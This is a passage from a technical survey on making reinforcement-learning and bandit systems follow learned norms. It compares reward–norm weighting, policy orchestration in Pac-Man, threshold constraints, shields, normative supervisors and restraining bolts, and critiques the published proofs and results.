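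*L*(*T*) grows more slowly than the second term, which is proportional to *T*. *L*(*T*) is proportional to *T* raised to the power (1 + *z*)/2, multiplied by the logarithm of *T*, where *z* is a constant between 0 and 1. If *z* is 0.1, going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies *L*(*T*) by about 19 and the second term by 100. As the number of rounds increases, average regret from *L*(*T*) therefore falls toward zero, while average regret from the second term stays constant.

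The two films show why learning cannot remove the second term. At σ = 0.25, even with exact estimates for both films, a learner picks B every time and loses 0.4 points of reward per round. Its regret is 400 after 1,000 rounds and 4,000 after 10,000. This regret comes entirely from following the norm, and it disappears only if the norm and the reward favour the same films.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also conclude that the ordinary bound returns when norm and reward are close. But the printed theorem defines *D* by adding the sizes of the norm and reward weights, and that sum is not zero when the weights agree. Their conclusion depends on an earlier line of the proof, which uses the difference between the weights. The proof also subtracts the chosen option's combined score from the best reward, when it should subtract the option's reward. For the two films at σ = 0.25, this gives a loss of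 0.1 per round, but the real loss is 0.4. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how much reward a designer should expect to lose.

The second theorem takes the best action to be the one with the highest weighted score, using an ideal weight, σ\*, and the true norm. Choosing film B is no longer a mistake if σ\* is 0.25. The bound becomes

max(σ\*, σ) × *L*(*T*) + max(1 − σ\*, 1 − σ) × *L*(*N*)

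Both terms grow more slowly than the number of rounds they cover, so the learner should approach the best weighted choice.

The slower growth is safe to expect only when the weight is right and the teaching has produced an accurate norm, conditions the theorem does not state. If the ideal weight is 0.25 and somebody sets the slider to 0.75, the learner picks A in every round. Measured by the ideal weight, it loses 0.5 points each time, so its total loss grows in proportion to *T*. The norm term counts errors only over the *N* teaching questions, but a mistaken norm score keeps affecting choices for all *T* rounds after release. Neither theorem limits the number of violations, so the experiments are the only evidence on that.

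### The film experiment

In the film experiment, the learner chose one of 100 users for each film and fitted separate genre weights for every user. The teacher answered questions about 200 films. Balakrishnan and colleagues then tested the learner on different films, so it had to generalise from genres. They ran each setting five times, with a different set of teaching films each time, and reported the averages.

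They compared it with the learner that had the exact rule. Russo and colleagues explain that in that case Thompson sampling needs no change except removing the forbidden options. The table shows average regret per recommendation and total violations over 50,000 recommendations, after 50,000 teaching questions. "Adaptive" means the learner chose its questions by Thompson sampling.

| Learner | Regret, adaptive | Violations, adaptive | Regret, random | Violations, random |
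|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 0.220 | 0 | 0.222 | 0 |
| σ = 0 | 0.288 | 322 | 0.289 | 1 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.242 | 349 | 0.245 | 7 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.224 | 525 | 0.205 | 200 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.212 | 2,198 | 0.183 | 2,582 |
| σ = 1 | 0.182 | 23,390 | 0.182 | 27,541 |

With random questions, lowering σ from 1 to 0.75 removed about 90% of violations and raised regret by only 0.001. Most of the reward-only learner's violations must therefore have added almost nothing to its reward. With 100 users to choose from, there was usually one who would like the film and was allowed to see it.

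At σ = 0.5, the learner with random teaching even had lower regret than the one with the exact rule. Its 200 violations could explain at most 0.004 of the 0.017 difference per recommendation, since each could have added at most one point of reward. Perhaps the norm score directed the learner toward fewer users, which reduced exploration, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

The system learned the norm better from random questions than from adaptive ones. At σ = 0, where only the norm counts, violations fell from 177 after 5,000 random questions to none after 100,000. With adaptive questions, violations fell from 787 to 489, but not steadily. Balakrishnan and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

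A likely reason, though they did not test it, is that Thompson sampling treats each "acceptable" from the teacher as a reward. It would ask mostly about users for whom it expects approval and learn little about the others. Their norm scores would stay uncertain, and because that uncertainty never shrinks after release, a high draw would sometimes select one of them. Random questions cover all users about equally. Seeking approval is sensible once the system is in use, but while it is learning the limits of the norm, it should also ask about cases the teacher might refuse.

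The learner received a lot of teaching. With 200 films and 100 users, there are only 20,000 possible questions, so a run of 50,000 must include repeats. Even the smallest test, with 5,000 questions, averaged 50 per user. When those questions were chosen at random, the learner at σ = 0.25 committed 258 violations, or about one in every 200 recommendations. Few parents would answer even 50 questions, and their answers would be less consistent than this teacher's, which came from an invented table of ages and genres.

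### When obeying the norm always costs reward

The second experiment used patient records for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and is hard to dose correctly. The learner was given 39 features of each patient, such as age and other medicines, and earned reward for choosing the correct dose from low, medium or high. Balakrishnan and colleagues invented two further features and distributed them at random among the patients. They supposed that warfarin would badly damage the quality of life of anyone who had both, and added a "no dose" option for those patients.

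The results below come from 20,000 trials after 50,000 teaching questions:

| Learner | Regret, adaptive | Violations, adaptive | Regret, random | Violations, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 0.528 | 0 | 0.527 | 0 |
| σ = 0 | 0.759 | 93 | 0.732 | 136 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.522 | 2,705 | 0.523 | 183 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.380 | 4,941 | 0.393 | 4,173 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.368 | 5,049 | 0.368 | 4,989 |
| σ = 1 | 0.368 | 5,142 | 0.370 | 5,111 |

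In the film experiment, the norm ruled out some users but left other good choices. Here, for a patient with both features, it rules out every option that can earn reward. The size of the loss fits this explanation. The reward-only learner's 5,111 violations are about a quarter of the trials, the expected share of patients with both features if each feature occurs in half of them. It was therefore probably giving warfarin to almost everyone who should not have had it. If a correct dose earns 1, a regret of 0.37 means the reward-only learner was right for about 63 per cent of patients. Losing that reward for a quarter of patients lowers the average reward by 0.16 per patient, which matches the increase in regret for the exact-rule learner.

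For the most favourable setting, σ = 0.25 with 50,000 examples, the paper's text gives a different figure of about 1,500 violations in 20,000 trials, against nearly 20,000 for the other learners. The results tables contain nothing close to 20,000. They list 2,705 violations for the adaptive learner with 50,000 examples and 1,488 for the one with 5,000, so the 1,500 in the text may come from the wrong row. With random questions there were far fewer violations, 183, or fewer than one patient in a hundred.

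With more adaptive teaching, this learner's violations at σ = 0.25 rose to 4,714 after 100,000 questions, although they stayed below 100 at σ = 0. Only the order of the norm scores matters at σ = 0, but the distance between them also matters at σ = 0.25. Adaptive questions may have taught the learner to rank "no dose" first for these patients, but by too small a margin to outweigh the reward.

The form of the norm score may also have contributed. It is a weighted sum of features, and no weighted sum can exactly represent a rule that forbids treatment only when two features occur together. If each feature occurs independently in half of the patients, the best-fitting sum gives a dose of warfarin a norm score of 0.25 instead of 0 for patients with both. "No dose" then leads by 0.75 instead of 1, so a smaller reward can outweigh it. More examples of the same kind would not correct this. The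 designer would have to add a feature for the combination, which requires already knowing something about the norm.

### Scores without a common unit

With random teaching and σ = 0.5, the learner broke the norm in 0.4 per cent of film recommendations and in 21 per cent of warfarin trials. A value of σ that works in one system may therefore not work in another, even when rewards and norm scores run from 0 to 1 in both.

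The difficulty is greater when the ranges differ. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) shows this with three actions and two objectives. A learner with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 correctly favoured the second objective. When the rewards for the first were multiplied by 20, as might happen with a change of unit, the learner switched to the best action for the first, because its effective weights had become 2 and 0.9. The paper's method limits how much each objective can change the policy in one update, and changing the unit does not affect that limit.

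Another remedy is to put the scores on a common scale before combining them. *MORAL* (2022) divides each reward by the total reward collected by a policy trained to imitate the relevant expert. For the film recommender, a designer could similarly divide a film's expected viewing time by the time the child spends on a typical film that the parents chose. It then no longer matters whether time is measured in minutes or hours, but the designer still has to decide how much enjoyment should count against suitability. *MORAL* infers its weights from people's preferences. Parents could compare a few pairs of evenings, which is probably easier than choosing a weight between 0 and 1.

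*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) presents a method that learns constraints from demonstrations, using Scobee and Sastry's approach, and then models how people trade objectives against one another, including how they depart from strict rationality. This is useful for a system meant to predict or support human decisions. It is less suitable for enforcing a norm, because people who regularly give in to temptation would teach the learner to do the same.

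### A norm that stays as it was at release

The advantage of freezing the norm estimate is that a child's ratings cannot change it, so a thousand five-star reviews of horror films will not raise horror's norm score. *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* presents the norm as a guideline that the learner should not update from experience after release.

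The learner's behaviour can still change. Suppose σ is 0.7 and the learner at first estimates film A's reward at 0.8. The combined score is 0.59 for A and 0.62 for B, so the learner recommends B. Further ratings then raise its reward estimate for A to the true value of 0.9, which raises A's combined score to 0.66, and the learner switches to A. The norm score and the weight have not changed. Parents who checked the recommendations in the first week would have seen nothing wrong. The system records only the reward after release, and the reward has improved.

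The system also gives no sign of mistakes in the norm itself. If the learner gave film A a norm score of 0.95 by mistake, it would prefer A at every setting of σ, so moving the slider toward the norm would not help. A low σ, which a parent might reasonably choose out of caution, gives errors in the norm score the most influence. To find either problem, somebody has to check a sample of recommendations against what the parents actually want.

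Norms can also change for legitimate reasons, as when a child grows up or a doctor revises a treatment guideline. Rossi and Mattei ask how a system, or a person using it, can keep its ethical boundary consistent with the surrounding community's norms after release, but they leave the question open. In the demonstration, a parent can update the norm by adding examples, if the parent notices that it needs updating.

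The arrangement also assumes that one person sets the norm and another supplies the reward. In a 2018 VentureBeat interview, Nicholas Mattei discussed people who set rules for themselves, such as spending less time on their phones. "But if you can express them, you can also override them," he said. According to the article, such users might ask a friend or relative to control the settings. Francesca Rossi added that the method dealt with single recommendations and could not restrict a sequence of individually harmless choices, such as repeatedly checking notifications.

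### A threshold in place of a weight

Daulton, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints*, replaced the exchange rate with a minimum standard. They worked at Facebook on a system that chooses the quality at which to upload a user's video. Higher quality is better for viewers but makes the upload slower and more likely to fail. They wanted to raise quality without making uploads less reliable than under the existing policy.

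In each round, the algorithm draws one plausible model of reward and reliability. It discards every option whose predicted reliability is more than a fraction α below that of the existing policy, then takes the remaining option with the highest predicted reward. If α is 0.01 and the existing policy's predicted success rate is 95 per cent, the minimum is about 94 per cent, so the algorithm discards an option with a predicted rate of 90 per cent however good the picture would be. It then observes whether the upload succeeded and updates its estimates.

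On 1,000 randomly generated problems with 100 options each, the algorithm learned to meet the standard in most individual rounds. A second algorithm, which had to meet the standard only in total, offset bad rounds against good ones and broke the standard in over 40 per cent of rounds at the looser settings. A third, which tried an option only after strong evidence that it was safe, never broke the standard but had much higher regret. Daulton and colleagues preferred to apply the standard to each upload, since an average could hide poor service for people with particular devices or connections. Their algorithm still broke it occasionally, because a random draw can overestimate an option's reliability.

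They also tested the new algorithm on a live service that handled millions of uploads a day. Every version of ordinary Thompson sampling they tried reduced reliability, but many settings of the new algorithm improved both quality and reliability. This is stronger evidence of practical use than the film and warfarin experiments provide, although reliability is an engineering target and much easier to measure than suitability for a child.

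The learner received feedback on both quantities after every upload, so it could correct its estimate of each. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) addresses the same kind of problem and also depends on such feedback. Its learner must keep the expected cost under a limit in every situation, and observes both a cost and a reward after each action. A hospital might record side effects in this way. A family recommender seldom receives such a report, because a child who enjoyed a forbidden film has no reason to mention that it was forbidden.

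A designer could still apply a minimum to a norm score learned before release. With a minimum of 0.5, the recommender would exclude film A, even if A's rating rose, and choose film C, the compromise it could not select with any fixed weight. But if the teacher's examples had led the learner to give A a norm score of 0.6, A would meet the minimum and the recommender would choose it for its higher reward.

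## Switching between a norm-following policy and a reward-seeking one

A film recommender can evaluate each choice separately, because tonight's film has little effect on which films are available tomorrow. In a game or on a road, each action also affects which situations come next, so the learner has to plan. Noothigattu and colleagues adapted the method of weighting reward against a norm to such tasks, and called the result policy orchestration. The system learns two complete policies, one for reward and one for the norm, and a contextual bandit selects which one acts at each step.

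### How the bandit chooses a policy

The reward policy comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. The norm policy comes from demonstrations: inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward that would explain them, and the system trains a policy to earn that norm reward. The bandit then treats the two policies as its two options and repeats these steps:

1. Describe the current situation by a few features.
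2. For each policy, draw plausible weights for those features by Thompson sampling and compute a predicted value.
3. Carry out the action that the policy with the higher value recommends.
4. Record the reward from the environment and the norm reward for that action.
5. To the first, add the reward that the reward policy could expect from the new situation onward. To the second, add the norm reward that the norm policy could expect.
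6. Combine the totals as σ × reward + (1 − σ) × norm reward, and update the estimate for the policy that acted.

The norm's weight, 1 − σ, is the paper's λ.

Noothigattu and colleagues argue against using the norm policy throughout, even though that might seem safer. They note that people who demonstrate a norm well may be poor at earning reward, and that demonstrations may be too expensive or dangerous to collect everywhere. A learner that combines the policies might also find behaviour that obeys the norm and earns more than any demonstrator did.

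### Merging the two aims earlier

A designer could also merge the aims before training the final policy. They could mix recordings of the reward-seeking policy with the demonstrations and infer a single reward from both, or they could add the norm reward to the environment's reward. Either way, the system ends up with one policy, and the designer still has to decide how much each aim counts.

Noothigattu and colleagues keep the two policies separate and have a bandit choose between them at each step, because an observer can then see which policy acted. This would not be visible with a single merged policy. Suppose a self-driving car passes a school too fast. If the reward-seeking policy was in control, the bandit chose the wrong policy. If the norm-following policy was in control, the fault probably lies in the demonstrations or in what the system inferred from them.

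However, the record of which policy acted does not show why it chose a particular action, and Noothigattu and colleagues accept that the policies themselves may be unreadable. The record also doesn't show that the demonstrations were a good source for the norm. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) criticises the common practice of training agents on human feedback without asking whether that feedback is suitable. It also distinguishes doing the right thing from doing it for a relevant reason. Someone who donates to a medical charity because most doctors have brown eyes has done the right thing for an irrelevant reason, and the record would not reveal a similar flaw in a machine.

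### The Pac-Man experiment

In Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. The player earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses one point with every step. If a ghost catches the player, the player loses 500 points and the game ends. Two capsules each make the ghosts edible for 40 frames, and eating a ghost earns 200 points. Noothigattu and colleagues chose "do not eat ghosts" as the norm, so obeying it means giving up points.

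The researchers generated the demonstrations with a policy instead of collecting them from people. They trained the policy with a penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost, made 3 per cent of its moves random to imitate human error, and recorded 100 demonstrations. Over 100 games, the reward policy averaged 1,675.86 points out of a possible 2,170. The norm policy averaged 1,268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game, or three in all. A player who eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370, so switching could add only about 100 points per game to the norm policy's score without breaking the norm.

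With a moderate weight on the norm, the bandit learned to use the norm policy whenever at least one ghost was edible and the reward policy otherwise. It therefore began each game with the reward policy, switched to the norm policy when Pac-Man ate a capsule, and switched back when the ghosts recovered. This division is sensible because Pac-Man can break the norm only while a ghost is edible. *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the pattern appeared only at moderate weights above a tipping point.

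The bandit had an easy version of the problem because its only feature, apart from a constant, was the distance to the nearest edible ghost, which is almost enough to determine when the norm applies. The researchers restricted the input this way to highlight the switching. A family recommender would need an equally clear signal, such as whether the child was watching alone. The published counts come from test games played after 100 training games, so they exclude any ghosts that Pac-Man ate while the bandit was learning.

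### Why the behaviour jumps

When the norm's weight was 0.215 or less, Pac-Man ate many ghosts. Above 0.22, it ate almost none.

The paper doesn't give a predicted location for this jump, but its learned weights allow a rough estimate. Inverse reinforcement learning gave a weight of −970.59 to eating a ghost, +2.84 to eating a dot, +55.07 to winning and −234.34 to losing, all in thousandths. The researchers rescaled these weights so that their total size was similar to that of the game's rewards, which makes the penalty for eating a ghost about 930. The game's reward for eating one is 200. If only the current step counts, eating a ghost is worthwhile when 200σ is greater than 930(1 − σ), where σ is the weight on the game's rewards and 1 − σ is the weight on the norm. The two sides are equal when the norm weight is 200/1,130, or about 0.18.

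The real jump came slightly later, as it would if a ghost were worth about 260 points. The estimate was unlikely to match exactly, because it ignores the rest of the game and the bandit chooses between whole policies, not whether to eat each ghost. But the same arithmetic explains why the change is so sudden. Each ghost adds about 8 to the combined score at a norm weight of 0.17 and subtracts about 3 at 0.18. Pac-Man can eat at most four ghosts in a game, so the best number drops straight from four to none, and somebody who would tolerate one ghost per game could not get that result from any weight.

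The film recommender changed more gradually, and Rossi and Mattei describe its weight as a way to move smoothly between the extremes. It made thousands of choices whose gaps in reward and norm score varied, so they flipped at different weights. In Pac-Man, every ghost has the same value and penalty, so all the choices flip at the same weight. If ghosts were worth 50, 200 and 800 points, the estimated break-even weights would be 0.05, 0.18 and 0.46, and raising the norm's weight would remove one kind of violation at a time.

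Allowing random policies doesn't remove the jump. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one aim without doing worse on another. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) explains that linear weights can reach all such policies when random policies are allowed, but can miss some otherwise. In Pac-Man, tossing a coin before each game to choose between eating four ghosts and eating none gives an average of two. As with the coin toss between film schedules, the mixture's combined score is midway between the two extremes' scores, so it never beats the better extreme.

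*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports experiments in which many different weights led to the same solutions. Chebyshev weighting, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal, found some solutions that linear weights missed. But non-linear formulas can complicate training. In one described in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the effective weights change with each batch of training data, and the algorithm's usual limit on large updates does not account for this change.

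A jump also makes a tested system fragile. With a norm weight of 0.25, Pac-Man does not eat the ghosts. If each ghost were later worth 350 points, the estimated break-even weight would rise to 0.27, and a system that kept learning would probably start eating them again, although nobody had changed the norm or its weight. An online learner's rewards can change whenever its users' tastes change.

### Problems at the hand-over

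Each estimate of future reward in step 5 assumes that its own policy will stay in control. Suppose Pac-Man reaches a junction beside an edible ghost, and ignore everything else in the game. The reward policy would eat the ghost and earn 200 points. The norm policy would walk away and incur no penalty. At equal weights, the formula values the junction at half of 200 plus half of 0, which is 100. But eating the ghost is worth 100 − 465 = −365, and walking away is worth 0. The formula combines the points from breaking the norm with the lack of a penalty from obeying it, so it can overvalue moves toward a violation.

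A switch can also put a policy in a situation it never trained on. Suppose a car's norm policy learned from drivers who approach schools at 40 kilometres an hour, but it takes over from the reward policy near a school at 90. Braking as gently as those drivers did would not be enough, and the norm policy has no example of what to do instead. This problem has little chance to arise in a small maze, because a policy trained there by trial and error will have visited most positions. Noothigattu and colleagues did not test for this failure.

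Rossi and Mattei raise the wider problem that a system built from ethically bounded parts may not itself be ethically bounded. They think it is more realistic to hope that designers can learn something about the whole system from its parts than to hope that the parts will guarantee its behaviour. One precaution for the car would be to train the norm policy starting from the speeds and positions in which the reward policy is likely to leave the car.

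### Combining actions instead of switching policies

*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, a follow-up to the Pac-Man study by Arie Glazier and co-authors, compares three other ways to combine the policies. A greedy method takes the action with the highest value under either policy. A weighted average mixes the probabilities that the two policies give each action. The third method uses multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of how people deliberate. In each round, it picks either reward or the norm at random, according to their weights, and adds each action's advantage over the others on that aim to the action's score. Similar actions lower each other's scores. After many rounds, the program takes the action with the highest score.

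The two models differ when one action is a compromise between reward and the norm. Suppose the reward policy picks three actions with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the norm policy picks them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average of the two policies gives the middle action, the compromise, a probability of 1/3 and at least one of the others 1/3 or more, so the compromise can never be the single most likely choice. People often prefer a compromise, and the psychological model can reproduce this.

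In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) ask when it is acceptable to break a norm, such as whether a driver should exceed the speed limit in an emergency. They tested methods for combining a norm-following policy with a reward-seeking one on 100 random grids, where one action in ten failed and produced a random move. A psychological model reached the goal in fewer steps than a weighted average and broke fewer constraints. But the demonstrations came from a computed optimal policy, and no people took part, so the results support the model as a way to combine policies but don't show that it makes the trade-offs people would make.

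Mixing action probabilities can produce intermediate behaviour, but it can also sacrifice a lot of reward. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, using ten text-based games in which annotators had labelled actions such as killing and deception. They took agents trained only for game points and mixed each agent's action probabilities with those from a classifier that recognises a particular kind of harmful action. The table gives violations as a percentage of those committed by an agent that acts at random. For the mixed agents, the killing figure comes from a version steered away from killing, while the points and total violations are averages over versions steered away from different kinds of harmful action.

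| Agent | Points | Killings | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| Mixed, norm weight 0.5 | 15.6 | 101 | 100 |
| Mixed, norm weight 1 | 11.9 | 50 | 95 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 102 | 106 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |

Mixing the two policies at equal weights lost almost half the points. An agent from earlier work, trained with a penalty for harmful actions, kept 93 per cent of the points with only slightly more violations. Perhaps the mixed agent kept interrupting its own plans because it drew each action separately. Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that their method needs no retraining and can target one kind of harm. At full weight, it halved killings compared with random play.

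### A test on a mobile network

*Objective-Aware Policy Orchestration for O-RAN Service Provisioning* (Racedo, Jaumard and colleagues, 2026) applies orchestration to a simulated mobile network. A bandit selects one of four policies to route traffic and allocate computing power for a whole period. Three follow fixed aims (the shortest path, the least delay or the least energy), and reinforcement learning produced the fourth. The bandit receives the network operator's current priority, such as saving energy, along with a traffic forecast and recent performance figures. It loses 0.05 points each time it changes policy, which discourages needless switching.

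A bandit that predicted scores with an ensemble of decision trees averaged 0.751. The best single policy averaged 0.720, and a fixed set of switching rules averaged 0.705. Linear Thompson sampling, the kind of bandit used in the Pac-Man experiment, averaged 0.685, below two of the single policies. Racedo and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that each feature has a fixed, additive effect on the score. A good result in Pac-Man with one informative feature therefore may not carry over to a setting where many features interact.

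The test evaluated each period separately and started every policy from the same conditions, so it could not reveal problems that build up over repeated hand-overs. The limits it imposed were technical, such as bounds on network performance, and none were norms learned from people.

The scoring rule avoids one weakness of a linear weight. A period scores between 0 and 1 if the system meets every hard limit, and between −1 and −0.1 if it breaks any, so a period with a violation can never outscore a compliant one, however good the performance. But the bandit maximises the average score. A policy that scores 0.9 in 95 per cent of periods and −0.5 in the rest averages 0.83, so the bandit would choose it over one that always complies and scores 0.8.

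## Blocking forbidden actions

The bandit in the mobile network could allow occasional violations in exchange for a better average. A shield is meant to prevent violations by checking every action before the system carries it out. When the learner proposes an action, the shield checks it against a rule and a model of what may follow. The shield then passes the action on, removes it from the options or replaces it with an allowed one. In the film experiment, the learner with the exact rule had a simple shield.

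### Looking more than one step ahead

Suppose an electric taxi must never stop on a motorway. Its battery will last another 30 kilometres, and the first exit is 40 kilometres away. Joining the motorway breaks no rule, so a shield that checked only the next action would allow it, and the taxi would then run out of charge before the exit whatever it did. The shield has to stop the taxi from joining, while it can still go and charge.

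To find such points in advance, a program can work backward from the violations:

1. Mark every situation that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every situation in which each available action could lead to a marked one.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
4. In all other situations, block any action that could lead to a marked one.

Every unmarked situation then has at least one allowed action that leads to another unmarked situation. A taxi that starts in an unmarked situation can therefore keep going without a violation.

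*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Mohammed Alshiekh and co-authors, builds shields automatically from a simplified model of the environment and a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The shield does not depend on how the learning algorithm works, so it can stay the same even if an online learner's policy changes every day. In the paper's tests, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones in every scenario and learned better in most.

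### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the rule is right, the model is right and the system recognises its situation correctly. A rule against every stop on the motorway would prevent the taxi from braking for an accident. A model that ignores cold weather might predict a range of 50 kilometres when the real range is 30. A faulty gauge would have the same effect even with a perfect model. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the method's main downside is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. For a family recommender, the weakest point is probably recognising the situation, because genre labels can mislead.

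A battery can also fail without warning, so a shield that blocks every action that could lead to a violation may never let the taxi leave the depot. A probabilistic shield blocks an action only when the chance of a violation exceeds a threshold. But the threshold applies to each decision separately, and the risk accumulates over many decisions. If the chance of a breakdown is 1 per cent on each trip, the chance of at least one breakdown in 100 trips is 63 per cent. At 0.1 per cent per trip, it is still about 10 per cent.

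A shield also needs the probabilities, which it can estimate from experience, but rare events take a lot of experience to estimate. After 20 trips without a breakdown, a true breakdown rate as high as 14 per cent is still plausible, because at that rate about one in twenty sets of 20 trips would have no breakdown. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent by the same standard takes 299 trips without a breakdown.

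### Effects on the learner

A cautious shield with a learned model can block the actions that would provide the data to correct that model. If the shield allows motorway trips only after 299 successful ones, and the taxi has no other source of data, the taxi will never make the first. The learner also gets no reward data from those trips, so its estimate of their reward stays at its initial value. The designer has to get the evidence elsewhere, such as from a simulator, human drivers or other taxis.

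A learner trained with a shield can also be unsafe once the shield is removed. Suppose the learner proposes joining the motorway, the shield sends the taxi to charge instead, and the passenger later gives five stars. If the program credits the rating to the proposed action, the estimated value of joining the motorway rises. The shield still blocks that action, but without the shield the taxi would join the motorway. If the program credits the rating to charging instead, the learner has no information about joining the motorway and may try it as exploration.

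Penalizing the learner for each blocked proposal gives it an incentive to stop proposing forbidden actions. But if the learner commits few violations while the shield is blocking those actions, that doesn't show it has learned the norm. To find out, the designer would have to count the blocked proposals or test the learner in a simulator without the shield.

### Normative supervisors

Laws contain exceptions, exceptions to exceptions, and permissions that override general bans. In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced the normative supervisor, which adds a theorem prover (a program that derives conclusions from rules and facts) to a trained learner. The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for expressing duties that allows additional facts to overturn a conclusion.

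*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes how this logic separates strict rules, defeasible rules and defeaters. A strict rule has no exceptions, such as "every taxi is a vehicle". A defeasible rule holds unless there is evidence against it, such as "a vehicle on the road must not stop". A defeater blocks a conclusion without proving the opposite. For example, a defeater can lift the ban on stopping when a passenger is getting out, but it does not require the taxi to stop. Computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set, so the prover can run while the system is in use.

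At each step, the supervisor describes the situation as a set of facts, derives which duties apply and removes the actions that would break them. The learner then takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. In tests on variations of Pac-Man, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues used the supervisor to make a trained player follow ethical rules without otherwise changing its learned behaviour. Because the rules are outside the learner, if a city banned stops in a particular street, the taxi could comply the same day without retraining.

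However, Alcaraz points out that the supervisor may allow an action that complies now but makes a later violation unavoidable. The supervisor would let the taxi join the motorway, because joining breaks no rule. A shield built by working backward avoids this but, unlike the supervisor, needs a model of each action's consequences.

### Restraining bolts

Another approach leaves every action available and rewards the learner for following a rule over time. The name comes from a device in *Star Wars* that limits what a droid can do. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, give the example of a robot that earns reward for delivering drinks and snacks at a party. The bolt's rule is that each guest gets exactly one drink and one snack, and that no minor gets alcohol. The robot observes only its own position and the locations of people and items. The bolt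 has separate sensors for each guest's identity, age and past deliveries. After every action:

1. The bolt reads its sensors and updates the stage that the rule has reached, such as "the first guest has a drink but no snack".
2. It sends the robot this stage and, when the rule calls for it, an extra reward.
3. The robot adds the extra reward to its ordinary reward and learns as usual.

This setup resembles a reward machine, except that the learner never receives the facts that determine each stage. The same bolt can therefore work with different robots.

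De Giacomo and colleagues offer a proof that an ordinary learning algorithm can use the robot's own observations and the stage to find the best policy for the combined reward. But one step assumes that the observations and the stage are enough to predict the bolt's next readings. In their test, the guests sat in fixed places, so the robot could learn which seat not to serve alcohol to. If the guests changed seats every evening, it could not tell who was a minor before serving them.

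The robot learned to serve two guests correctly after about a minute of simulation. In the video game Breakout, two players with different abilities both learned to clear columns of bricks from left to right. The researchers chose the time limits so that the learned policy always followed the rule. The tests therefore show that the method can work, but not how often it fails within a fixed time.

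A bolt doesn't guarantee compliance during training or afterward. De Giacomo and colleagues assume that the learner trains in a simulator first. The bolt's designer also needs to know roughly how large the ordinary rewards are. If an online learner's ordinary rewards grow after release, the bolt's extra reward may become too small to influence its behavior.

In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) replaced rewards for compliance with penalties for violations. Their case studies included exceptions and duties with a time element. Their later paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, identifies two weaknesses of this version. Designers had to find the penalties by trial and error, which made it hard to prioritize one norm over another, and any change in the norms required retraining.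 The new version treats each norm as a separate objective and ranks them.

### When every option breaks a norm

Suppose the taxi is already on the motorway with an almost empty battery. It can stop in a traffic lane, which breaks one serious norm, or use an emergency lane and park in a works entrance, which breaks two minor ones. A shield that only removes forbidden actions would remove both options, so the designer must specify a fallback.

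Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues designed their supervisor partly to handle conflicting requirements and situations in which compliance is impossible. Alcaraz objects that the learner that such a supervisor oversees has estimated only reward, so when it must choose among forbidden actions, it has no estimate of the further violations each would cause.

A learner that predicts violations can make this comparison, but the result depends on how it weights them. If every violation counts as one, it stops in the traffic lane. If the serious violation counts as ten and each minor one as one, it takes the emergency lane, but eleven minor violations would still outweigh the serious one. Under a strict order of norms, no number of minor violations can outweigh a serious one.

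Committing a small violation now may prevent a worse one later, but most learning algorithms discount the future, so a distant violation counts for less than an immediate one. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a violation 20 steps away counts about 12% as much as an immediate one. Alcaraz therefore recommends not discounting violations when the task has a definite end.

### Duties that begin with a breach

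A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only after someone has broken another obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it fails, ought to place an order next. Because a good policy may seldom reach the situation where the second duty applies, the paper's test forces the agent into a breach and checks what it ought to do from there.

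When one party breaks a duty, the second duty this triggers may also fall on someone else. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) cites the Act's provision on notified bodies, the organisations that assess whether AI systems meet its requirements. If a notified body stops meeting its own obligations, the authority that appointed it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the appointment. A rule set that covered only notified bodies would omit the authority's duty.

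A shield can make sure medicine is ordered if its rule requires an order after a shortage. If its designer treated a shortage as final, the shield has no instruction for what to do next. A supervisor can derive the duty to order from the shortage if it keeps a record of events. A restraining bolt can include "cabinet not full, no order yet" as one of its stages.

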